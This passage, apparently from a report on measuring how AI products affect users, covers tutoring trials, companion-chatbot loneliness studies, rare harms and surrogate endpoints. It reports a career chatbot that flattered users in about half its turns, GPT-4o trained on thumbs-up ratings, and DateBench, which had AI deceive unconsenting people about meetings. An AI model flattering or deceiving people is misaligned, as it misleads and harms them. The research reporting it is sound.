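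Users can also give higher ratings to a system that helps them less. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 13 people used three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot over six weeks. Participants often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more on average with the empathetic versions. The sample is too small to establish which version works best, but a company that relied on ratings might have chosen a different version from one that counted steps.

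Automated graders have the same weakness. In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026) adapted a chatbot for young people who look after a sick relative or friend. An AI judge preferred the adapted chatbot's replies to the original model's in 85% of the pairs where it reached a verdict, but caregivers who tried the adapted chatbot were more likely to call its replies brief and overly practical. The caregivers gave their opinions after a single session, so these also do not show whether the chatbot would make a caregiver's life easier over several months.

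The meaning of a measured difference depends on the comparison group. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, with both human tutoring and no tutoring. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. Without the untutored group, that result could have meant that neither kind of tutoring helped and students improved only because they were taking the test a second time.

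### Assigning access, encouragement or timing

The simplest design gives a randomly chosen half of the participants access to the product. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a four-week trial of this kind in English secondary schools. A software platform assigned students individually, so teachers could not give the AI tutor to their keenest students. The researchers blocked the control group from the relevant lessons in the tutor.

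Students in the same class often share a teacher and talk to one another, so researchers may have to assign whole classes, which makes the trial less informative. If a trial has 48 classes of 30 students and results within a class have a correlation of 0.1, the adjustment used earlier for reworded prompts divides the 1,440 students by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The trial is then about as informative as one with 370 students assigned individually. Adding classes helps much more than adding students to each class.

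A company can't easily withhold a product that is already public, but it can encourage a random half of people to use it. Suppose a pharmacy chain invites a random half of its customers to try the chatbot. In the following month, 40% of the invited customers use it, compared with 10% of the others, and 4.7% of the invited customers take more than the maximum daily dose, compared with 5.0% of the others. The invitation raised chatbot use by 30 percentage points and lowered the overdose rate by 0.3 percentage points. Dividing 0.3 by 0.30 gives a reduction of one percentage point among the people who used the chatbot because of the invitation.

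That calculation assumes that the invitation affects overdoses only by getting people to use the chatbot. An invitation that mentioned the dangers of paracetamol would break this assumption. Encouragement studies also need to be very large. Detecting a fall from 5.0% to 4.7% with 80% power takes about 80,000 people per group, but about 6,700 per group would be enough if everyone in one group used the chatbot and nobody in the other did.

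If a company plans to give the product to everyone eventually, it can randomize the timing. The pharmacy chain might introduce the chatbot in ten randomly chosen branches each month until all forty have it. Branches with the chatbot would be compared with those still waiting for it, and a winter wave of colds would affect both. No branches are left for comparison once the last ones start, so this design is poorly suited to effects that take a year to appear.

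### Keeping everyone in the analysis

Randomization makes the groups similar at the start, but people then stop using the chatbot, switch to something else or drop out of the study. Comparing only those who kept using the chatbot with the whole control group can mislead, because people who persist may be more careful or may be the ones the chatbot suits. Researchers usually address this with an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the chatbot with everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they used it.

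Oreopoulos and Low tested an AI tutor in remedial mathematics sessions, which students leave once their scores are high enough. If the tutor works, its most successful students leave, so an analysis of only those who remain would miss many of its successes. The researchers kept every student in the sample after they left, although 40% no longer attended by the last term. When they dropped the leavers as a test, the remaining students in the tutor group had starting scores 0.088 standard deviations below those in the control group, about twice the gap in the full sample. The estimated effect barely changed, but the researchers could not have known that in advance.

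Intent-to-treat analysis cannot replace outcomes that nobody recorded. Suppose the company assigns 1,000 people to the invented chatbot and 1,000 to their usual sources. In the chatbot group, 700 complete the final survey and 35 of them (5%) report exceeding the daily maximum. In the control group, 900 complete it and 63 (7%) report exceeding the maximum. The chatbot appears to help, but if 12% of the 300 missing chatbot users and 7% of the 100 missing control participants also exceeded the maximum, the totals would be 71 and 70, and the advantage would be gone. Researchers should therefore report dropout for each group, look for differences between those who left and those who stayed, and try hard to reach people who have stopped using the product.

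Researchers should also test people after they stop using the chatbot, because a test taken during the last week of use cannot distinguish learning from reliance. Someone who has learned from the chatbot to check labels for shared ingredients will still do so without it, while someone who has come to rely on it may do worse than before they started using it.

### Two trials of AI tutors

Two randomized trials of AI tutors in schools, both published in 2026, found gains of very different sizes.

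| Trial | What students received | Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teacher-led lessons using Google's Gemini, for eight weeks | Mathematics test written and scored by an outside firm | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Khan Academy practice with an AI tutor, over two school years | The district's regular mathematics test | +0.06 per school year |

A student at the 50th percentile of the class would move to about the 60th with the first effect and the 52nd with the second.

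Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone, which enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. Teachers introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a discussion. All the teachers received the same training before they knew which classrooms would use Gemini, so a difference in training cannot explain the result. The firm that scored the tests did not know which students had used Gemini.

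The estimated gain of 0.26 standard deviations has a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Dropout is unlikely to explain the gain, since 93% of the Gemini group and 91% of the control group who took the first test also took the last one. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That comparison depends on the typical rate of progress in low- and middle-income countries, which it implies is only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year.

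The effect also varied widely around the average. It was an estimated −0.08 in grade 7 and +0.35 in grade 8, though the grade 7 figure comes from only 16 classrooms. Students who started with better mathematics scores gained more, and a student one standard deviation below the average would have gained only about 0.06. A school therefore could not assume that its weakest students would receive the average benefit.

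In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose which grades in 18 middle schools would use Khan Academy, a math practice website, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. Other grades continued their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software. Students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and 0.08 in the second year.

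Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but few used it regularly. In the second year, the median student messaged it on a third of the days they practiced, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

The trial could not isolate Khanmigo's effect because students in the treated grades received the Khan Academy exercises and the AI tutor together. Isolating it would have required a third group with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo. The gains per hour of practice were similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without the tutor, but those estimates did not come from a randomized comparison, so the similarity does not prove that Khanmigo added nothing.

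In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan focuses on a larger estimate from the same trial, 0.14 standard deviations, which is the implied effect of a full year of active participation. It is the second-year effect of 0.084 divided by the roughly 60% of students who were still in the sessions. This calculation assumes that students stop benefiting when they leave. If they keep some of what they gained, 0.14 is too high. For a district that expects students to come and go, 0.084 is the better planning figure.

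### Why the tutors' results might differ

Chance accounts for part of the difference between the two school trials. Their estimates, 0.26 and 0.06, differ by about 0.20, which is not statistically significant given the uncertainty in both. The two grades within the Sierra Leone trial differed by more than twice as much.

Teacher involvement could plausibly explain the good result in Sierra Leone. Teachers there wrote the starting prompts, tied each lesson to the curriculum and walked around the room while students worked. Google and Fab AI call these contributions essential. But the trial compared the whole package with ordinary lessons, and pair work followed by class discussion might have helped without any AI. Researchers could test this by assigning some classrooms to the same lesson structure with a textbook instead of Gemini.

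The Tennessee students also had a teacher or specialist in the room, so an adult's presence is evidently not enough, and what the adult does may matter more. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit from AI that university instructors helped design. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of randomized experiments, includes a more direct test of guidance. In that experiment, 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering from slides alone, slides with an AI assistant, or slides with the assistant and a structured way of prompting it. Guided use raised scores on an unassisted test by 0.86 standard deviations, and unguided use by 0.09. The guidance came from a written framework, so the experiment is stronger evidence for structure in general than for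 teachers. In another experiment in the review, neither guided nor unrestricted access changed exam results.

Low use is the best-supported explanation for the small effect in Tennessee, because it appears directly in the message records. It is also common. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring program in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the intended two 30-minute sessions. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, classrooms averaged about 15 hours over the trial, more than the 12 the researchers had requested.

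That contrast does not show that more use produces more learning. Google and Fab AI state that students benefited more the more they used Guided Learning, and estimate a gain of 0.016 standard deviations per hour. But their method essentially divides the difference between the two groups by the difference in hours, so it assumes that every hour helps equally rather than testing this. Similarly, their estimate of 0.38 for students who completed 12 hours is roughly 0.26 divided by the 69% who reached that threshold, which assumes that a student who completed 11 hours gained nothing. Researchers could test the effect of more use by assigning some classrooms to one Gemini lesson a week and others to three.

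The trials also measured outcomes with different tests. In Sierra Leone, half of the test questions covered topics taught during the trial, which makes a gain easier to detect than on a general test like the one in Tennessee. Neither trial gave its students the other trial's test, so we don't know how much this explains the difference in results. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which will at least show whether their finding depends on the choice of test.

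Finally, the two results may differ because the tutors replaced different kinds of instruction. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas, while many control students in Tennessee were already using adaptive software. The same tutor could help a lot in Sierra Leone and very little in Tennessee. A school deciding whether to buy a tutor would therefore learn more from a trial whose control group had lessons like its own than from the average of the two results.

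These studies do not show how long the effects last. The researchers in Sierra Leone gave their final test as the lessons ended. In Tennessee, first-year use had no detectable effect on scores the following autumn, but the first-year effect was so small that the trial could not have detected whatever remained of it.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Companion chatbots raise a harder problem, because the people who use them most may differ from everyone else before they start. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, addressed part of this problem with random assignment. In the trial, which ran alongside OpenAI's log analysis, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.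 They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

People randomly assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People randomly assigned to voice at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text, but this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily.

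The finding that attracted most attention was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, whichever version they had. This is a correlation. The researchers did not assign the amount of time, so heavy use may have increased loneliness, or lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Adjusting for initial loneliness helps, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could still make someone both lonelier and more talkative. The evidence that voice's advantage shrank has a similar weakness, because it also depends on how much people chose to use the chatbot.

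Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. A change over the four weeks could have happened anyway.

A September 2026 study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues), followed people for much longer but did not assign them to conditions. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so at the end, and intensive users at the end reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person.

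The two surveys do not clearly establish the order of events. Chatbot use at the start was associated with well-being a year later only indirectly, through use at the end, which the researchers measured at the same time as well-being and time with other people. Someone who became depressed, stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot would produce the same pattern as someone whose chatbot had replaced their friends. The associations were also small: chatbot use one standard deviation higher was associated, through time with other people, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

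Dropout also makes the results less certain, because 62.9% of participants did not return for the second survey. This was largely because most of the original group had stopped using the website that recruited them. Those who dropped out tended to have used the chatbots more intensively and to have had higher well-being at the start, so losing these happy heavy users could make heavy use look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for dropout but acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from factors they did not measure.

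Both studies found that heavy use is associated with lower well-being, which is a good reason to investigate further. But they are much weaker evidence of harm than two randomized trials would be, because the same outside factor could explain both correlations. A stronger study would recruit willing Character.AI users, pay a random half of them to stop for a month, and then compare the two groups' well-being and time spent with friends. This would measure the effect of giving up the product, which may differ from the effect of starting it. Researchers would also need to watch for distress among people who rely on a companion.

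### When users misjudge a product's effect on them

People's reports of whether a product has helped them can be very wrong, though they would be much cheaper to collect than measurements of its effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found an example in a 2025 trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 software developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools.

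Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. They were experienced professionals judging their own work, and time is easy to measure, but they were still wrong about the direction of the effect. Users of a companion chatbot have a harder judgment to make, because they have to estimate how lonely they would have been without it.

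The 19% estimate has a wide interval, from about 2% to 39%, and describes tools from early 2025. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result ruled out zero effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI for. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI saved the most time, so the true speedup was probably larger.

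The update therefore changes the conclusion about productivity but not the one about self-reports. It also shows a problem other researchers will face as products become popular. The people who value a product most may be unwilling to risk losing it in a trial, and a trial without them will tend to underestimate its benefits. Randomizing who is encouraged to use the product avoids this problem, because nobody has to give it up.

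### Harms too rare for an ordinary trial

Some of the most serious possible effects, such as a suicide or a fatal overdose, are too rare for any of these trials to detect. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 would have a severe paracetamol overdose in a year without the invented chatbot, and that the chatbot doubles the risk. The earlier formula for 80% power gives the number of people needed in each group:

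*n* = 7.84 × (0.0001 × 0.9999 + 0.0002 × 0.9998) / (0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

Even in a trial with 470,000 people, researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. A trial with 981 people, like the one by MIT and OpenAI, would probably have no cases. If it had none, the true rate could still be as high as about 31 per 10,000 by the rule of three, far above the doubled risk.

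Incident reports are usually the first evidence of such a harm. A report with a transcript can show how the chatbot gave a dangerous dose, which lets the company fix the fault before anyone has measured its frequency. But reports cannot show how often the chatbot causes overdoses. If the invented chatbot had 5 million users, about 500 of them would have a severe overdose each year even if it had no effect. Twenty reports might mean that it caused twenty overdoses, or that twenty families happened to notice the app on a relative's phone. Publicity can also increase reports even if the number of overdoses stays the same.

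A case-control study can test the suspicion with far fewer people, because it starts from those who have already been harmed. Researchers might find 200 patients treated for a severe overdose and 800 similar people who had not overdosed, then check how many in each group had used the chatbot in the previous week:

| | Overdose patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot | 40 | 80 |
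| Did not use it | 160 | 720 |

The odds of having used the chatbot are 40 to 160 among the patients and 80 to 720 in the comparison group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 3.4. Because the harm is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so chatbot users appear to have roughly twice the risk of non-users.

People who asked about painkillers may already have been at higher risk of taking too many, because severe pain makes both more likely. The researchers should therefore choose a comparison group of people who were also in pain that week. They should also use app records where people agree to share them, because a patient in hospital may try harder than a healthy person to remember what they looked up.

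Researchers can study very large groups by matching a list of the chatbot's users, with permission, to hospital admissions, prescriptions or death certificates. This includes people who would never answer a survey, and it can continue for years after they delete the app. It misses overdoses that never reach a hospital, and people who agree to the matching may differ from those who refuse. Matching records doesn't make users and non-users comparable, but a company could combine it with a staggered rollout. If it gave the chatbot to half a million randomly chosen people six months before another half million, hospital records could reveal a difference that no survey could. The comparison would last only six months, so the company would expect about half as many cases per person as in the yearly calculation.

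### Consent and ethics review

Studies that measure harm to users can also harm their participants. Before a study starts, an ethics committee normally checks that the risks are reasonable, that participants know what they are agreeing to, and that they can leave without penalty. Studies of vulnerable users also need a plan for responding when a participant reports a crisis, and a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse.

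The longer studies in this section show some of what consent and privacy protection involve. A national ethics committee approved the trial in Sierra Leone, and the researchers obtained consent from parents and teachers and agreement from the students. Monitors at each school checked that only students with a parent's consent took part. The researchers recorded the students' conversations with Gemini and removed identifying details before analyzing them. Zhang and colleagues asked for consent again before the second Character.AI survey, which is good practice after a year because people's circumstances may have changed.

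Asking for consent can affect a study's results. People who know that a study concerns loneliness may answer differently, and those who refuse to take part may be the ones most at risk. For this reason, researchers sometimes get an ethics committee's approval to withhold the exact purpose until afterwards. Company product tests often receive no such review, since US federal rules on human research generally apply only to work that is federally funded or regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. A company that randomly gives some users a more flattering chatbot may be experimenting on their wellbeing without anyone outside the company having considered the risks.

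A product can also affect people who don't use it. DateBench, published in November 2026, tested AI on people who had not agreed to take part. They had no chance to weigh the risk of becoming attached to someone who did not exist, or of keeping an evening free for a meeting that would not happen. Nobody checked whether the promised meetings took place.

The missing check weakens both the findings and the ethics. A promise to meet is a surrogate measure, since people often agree to plans out of politeness and then cancel. DateBench therefore provides evidence about what people said in a conversation, but not about what they did afterwards. An ethics committee could reasonably have objected to both problems, because exposing people to a risk is harder to justify when the study cannot answer its question. Researchers could have recruited willing single people, told them that some of their conversations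 might be with an AI, and asked which invitations they would really accept, but they would still have had to follow up to learn whether anyone came.

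## Choosing the study a claim needs and combining results

Few companies could afford every study described so far, and most claims do not need them all. A dated copy of a help page is enough to show that the company behind the invented chatbot published a warning. The company might have to follow thousands of people for a month to show that the chatbot prevents overdoses.

### From a claim to a study

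Nobody can test the claim that a chatbot "helps patients with their medicines" until the company specifies which patients, which version of the chatbot, what counts as help and what the alternative is. The choice of people matters because a product can help some and not others. Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a company considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The vendor cites a high benchmark score and 32% faster completion of work requests, but the paper lists five groups with different goals, including junior engineers, security engineers and the people who use the finished software. A junior engineer, for example, could finish requests faster while learning less.

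Once a claim is worded exactly, its verb usually shows which of the seven kinds of claim it is, from claims about documents to claims about outcomes. "Can answer" describes a model, "answers" describes the public product, "understand" describes readers, and "is safer" or "saves time" describes an outcome.

The company should then choose the cheapest study that directly observes what the company is claiming. A cheaper study that only predicts the result is not enough to support the claim, though its findings can be a good reason to stop. If the model gives the wrong dose for a third of complete questions, a trial is probably not worth paying for. A more expensive study is not always better. A trial with 2,000 people would be a poor test of whether the chatbot ever recommends a dangerous dose, because a script can send far more odd questions than the participants would.

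Finally, the conclusion should be no stronger than the evidence. The figures in this table are invented, and real ones would need margins of error:

| Advertised claim | Cheapest study that observes it | Wording that a good result would allow |
|---|---|---|
| "We warn about shared ingredients" | Dated copies of the help pages and app screens | "Our help page carried the warning on December 1" |
| "Our AI knows medicine labels" | Benchmark through the API, with pharmacists checking the grader | "The model gave the right daily maximum for 96% of 500 complete questions" |
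| "Our app gives the right dose" | A random sample of the same questions, put to the public app | "In November, the app gave the right daily maximum for 94% of 200 questions" |
| "It works with the questions people really ask" | Pharmacists' review of a random sample of real conversations | "In 70% of 400 conversations, users supplied the necessary facts and got a correct answer" |
| "Easy to understand" | Comprehension test with people like the users | "Of 200 adults, 62% worked out how many tablets they could still take" |
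| "Helps you take the right amount" | Randomized decision experiment | "In an imagined situation, 68% of people with the chatbot counted out a safe number of tablets, compared with 60% of people with the leaflet" |
| "Makes painkillers safer" | Randomized trial with follow-up | "Over a month, 5% of people offered the chatbot exceeded the daily maximum, compared with 7% of the others" |

A company should not average results from different rows. If a chatbot scores 96% on the benchmark and 62% on the comprehension test, the average of 79% does not measure anything. The lower score is the more useful of the two because it suggests that the company should work on the wording of the chatbot's replies before trying to improve the model.

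### When a score can replace an outcome

The last row of the table is the most expensive to fill, so companies will look for an easier surrogate measure. Medical researchers use surrogates routinely. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, but researchers also learn less about harms from shorter, smaller trials.

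Blood pressure is a well-established surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that lowering blood pressure gives a patient no immediate benefit. But earlier trials showed that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so the maker of a new blood pressure drug only has to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

In the 1980s, extra heartbeats after a heart attack looked like another good surrogate, because patients who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients in whom suppression worked and randomly assigned 755 of them to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 people in the drug groups had died, compared with 26 in the placebo groups, and the researchers stopped the drugs early.

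The drugs had improved the surrogate but killed patients. The fact that people with fewer extra heartbeats tended to live longer did not show that suppressing the beats with a drug would lengthen anyone's life. The drugs evidently had another effect that could not be detected by counting heartbeats. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a similar failure in intensive care, where a drug for severe sepsis reversed shock in more patients within 72 hours but increased deaths.

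Warnings need careful wording too. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors later applied the trial's result to heart conditions not included in the trial.

Suppose the invented chatbot's company finds fewer overdoses among users whose chats score well on "asks about other medicines". This is like the evidence about extra heartbeats, because careful people may both have chats that score well and take fewer tablets. Before using the score as a surrogate, the company would need several experiments in which changes that raised the score also reduced overdoses.

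Even then, the score would be a reasonable substitute only when evaluating similar changes. A redesign that asked ten questions before every answer could score perfectly and drive impatient users to guess. The score can also stop predicting outcomes once developers train a model to raise it, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

A company can check whether the relationship still holds by collecting some true outcomes for each new version. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested such a method on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a system, using expensive, trusted scores for a small share of the prompts to correct an automated grader's cheap scores. With trusted scores for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. Without the correction, the grader's 95% confidence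 intervals never contained the true value. One version, built as an adversarial test, failed the check, so the method gave no estimate of its quality.

In that test, a trusted score cost only 16 times as much as a cheap one. A month of tablet diaries would cost far more than 16 automated verdicts, so the company would have many fewer true outcomes for the correction.

### Finding more cancers and improving health

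The results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening differ in how closely they relate to the outcome that matters most. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and to mark suspicious areas for them.

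Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using AI also led to 29% more cancers being found and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily improve health. Some grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness, and treating those does harm without benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive, so a fall in their number would suggest that screening had caught dangerous cancers earlier.

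There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the effect of AI could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they did.

The university's announcement is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases" and gives the 12% reduction without its margin of error. The women in the AI group had fewer interval cancers, but the trial does not establish that AI would reduce them elsewhere. The researchers had been more careful with an earlier result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference just missed statistical significance,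 and the researchers presented it as evidence that detection had not declined.

Gommers and colleagues do not report deaths from breast cancer, and a trial large enough to compare them might be impractical. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 women would die of breast cancer during the follow-up and that AI prevented a tenth of those deaths. The trial would then need about 740,000 women per group for 80% power, by the formula used earlier.

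A health service short of radiologists can still reasonably adopt the system. It needs to know that screening with AI is about as good as before and takes less of the radiologists' time, and the trial supports both. The trial does not provide the evidence needed to advertise that the system saves lives.

### Praise and pressure in a career chatbot

The Swedish researchers knew in advance which surrogate to measure. With a chatbot, auditors may have dozens of behaviors to count and little idea which of them affects users. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, tried to find out by examining every conversation from a completed trial. (The paper appeared in September 2026, ahead of a conference the following year.)

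In the trial, young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in a written survey. In the larger of its two studies, the chatbot group ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them. The researchers had assigned people at random, so they could attribute the difference to the chatbot, but they could not tell which part of the conversation had caused it.

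Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 turns in the conversations. Two people coded a sample of 200 turns. The researchers checked language models against the human coders, then used the models to code the rest.

A document check would have found little wrong with the chatbot's instructions in the larger study, which told it not to be overly agreeable and to ask "gently challenging" questions. But the chatbot praised participants in 51.7% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%. Excluding brief openers such as "Great", it still praised them in about a third of its turns. It was better at following instructions that an auditor could check by counting. For example, it kept its replies to one or two sentences, as instructed, 72% of the time.

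Praise appeared in 24% of turns for one participant and 73% for another, and the amount had no reliable link to any outcome. People who received more praise did report more doubt, but they had been more doubtful from the start, and the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for this. An auditor with only the transcripts might have blamed the praise for the participants' doubts. Everyone received some praise, so the data cannot show how people would have fared with none.

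Asking people to decide was the behavior linked to doubt. The survey asked for each decision once, while the chatbot almost always asked again when someone hesitated. Participants who received more demands for a decision ended the study more doubtful, even after the researchers adjusted for initial doubt, age and gender. Each additional standard deviation in demands was associated with about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt.

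These links are observational because the researchers did not randomly assign the demands. An indecisive person would receive more demands and probably have more doubts later. The result also comes from only 107 people and was the only one of 32 tested that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In the smaller study, the link was weaker and could easily have been due to chance. Nepal and colleagues call decision pressure the best-supported explanation in their data, not a proven cause. The lack of a link between praise and outcomes is also observational, so it does not show that flattery is harmless.

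An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks for each decision once or to one that asks again. It would need about 390 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in doubt with 80% power.

The chatbot's instructions were to get a decision at each step. An audit of how well it followed them would have counted the demands as a success.

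### Correcting a grader with 200 people

Statistical calibration, described earlier as a way to correct simulated answers, can also correct an automated grader. Suppose a grader predicts, for each of 10,000 replies from the invented chatbot, whether a typical reader would understand it. It predicts 80% comprehension. The company then tests 200 people, each on a reply drawn at random from the same source. The grader predicts that 78% of them will understand, but only 62% do:

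| | Person understood | Person did not understand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader predicted understanding | 116 | 40 | 156 |
| Grader predicted failure | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

Hullman and colleagues, who reject simulated answers as a plain substitute for human ones, describe a formula for this situation:

calibrated estimate = *H* − *λ*(*G*<sub>tested</sub> − *G*<sub>all</sub>)

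*H* is the human result, and the two *G* terms are the grader's predictions for the people tested and for the full set. The weight *λ* sets how much the grader's predictions affect the estimate. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 62% − (78% − 80%) = 64%. The grader predicts a slightly lower result for the 200 replies than for the full set, so the formula raises the human result by two points.

The grader adds very little precision. With the human results alone, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points. With the grader, it depends mainly on how much the grader's errors vary from person to person. The grader was wrong about 48 of the 200 people, and its predictions were 16 points too high on average, so the variance of its errors is 48/200 − 0.16² = 0.214. The new standard error is:

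√(0.214 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

The 10,000 automated predictions add about as much precision as testing 17 more people. A million predictions would not add noticeably more, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 people.

Choosing *λ* to minimize the standard error helps somewhat. The best value here is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 63.1% with a standard error of 3.0 points. This is equivalent to testing about 58 more people, a 29% increase in the effective sample size. Researchers have usually gained less from simulated answers. Hullman and colleagues cite work on two social surveys in which the gain was at most 14%.

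The method assumes that the 200 people and replies represent the full set, and that nobody used their results to train the grader. If the company tested only university students, the estimate would describe only their comprehension. Hullman and colleagues also wonder whether researchers who have enough human data to measure a model's errors would be just as happy using the human data alone. In this example, the human data alone would be nearly as good. The 200 tests were valuable mainly for showing that the grader's 80% prediction was about 16 points too high. Without them, the company could have published 80% with a margin of error under one point.

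### What testing with people costs

The strongest practical objection to human studies is that they are slow and expensive, and that the model may have changed before the results arrive. Kulveit and colleagues want more of these studies but concede that getting ethics approval, recruiting people and measuring their performance takes far longer than running a benchmark. The Oxford researchers who ran the experiment on medical advice call for testing with real users before release, but OpenAI had already withdrawn the model version used in their experiment by the time newspapers reported the results.

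A useful study can still be fairly cheap. The Oxford researchers paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, though the researchers' time and software would have cost much more. Twenty leaflet interviews of 45 minutes take 15 hours. The Oxford researchers finished recruiting in October 2024, 16 months before their paper appeared in a journal, but a company that tests its own product can read the results as soon as the last participant finishes.

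Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers share testing platforms, and point out that drug companies can already hire firms to recruit trial participants quickly. They also mention LMArena, a public ranking of AI models based on people's votes. LMArena shows that researchers can recruit people on a large scale, but the votes record which answer people prefer, not how the answer affects them.

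Some findings can still hold after a model is updated. If a quarter of users forget to mention their cold remedy, many will probably still forget after the update. The share of users who reach the right answer is less likely to stay the same, since a new model's questions may be better. Nepal and colleagues describe their results as a dated baseline and argue for repeating the measurement because models change.

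Without a test before release, customers are the first to encounter a fault. Suppose a confusing reply would lead 5% of readers to take too many tablets. If 100,000 people read it in the first month, about 5,000 would take too many. If the company interviewed 60 people before release, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them misread the reply this way, and the company could fix the wording in an afternoon.

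Delaying a good chatbot by three months also means nobody benefits from it in the meantime. A company that updates its product every week cannot run a month-long trial of each update. Cost and speed are therefore convincing reasons not to run a long trial every time, but weak reasons to skip a few weeks of testing before a product first gives people medical advice.

### Staged testing and when to repeat it

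Most of the disagreement about cost disappears if a company runs cheap tests often and expensive ones rarely. Kulveit and colleagues would save tests with real participants for systems close to release and for setting a baseline in a new field. Economides and colleagues propose automated grading before release, panels of experts during deployment, and psychological measurements of users afterwards. If the company behind the invented chatbot involved users only after release, it would catch a dangerous misreading too late. It could run the benchmark after every change, interview users and run a decision experiment before release, and start a longer trial at release.

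It should also decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test:

| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
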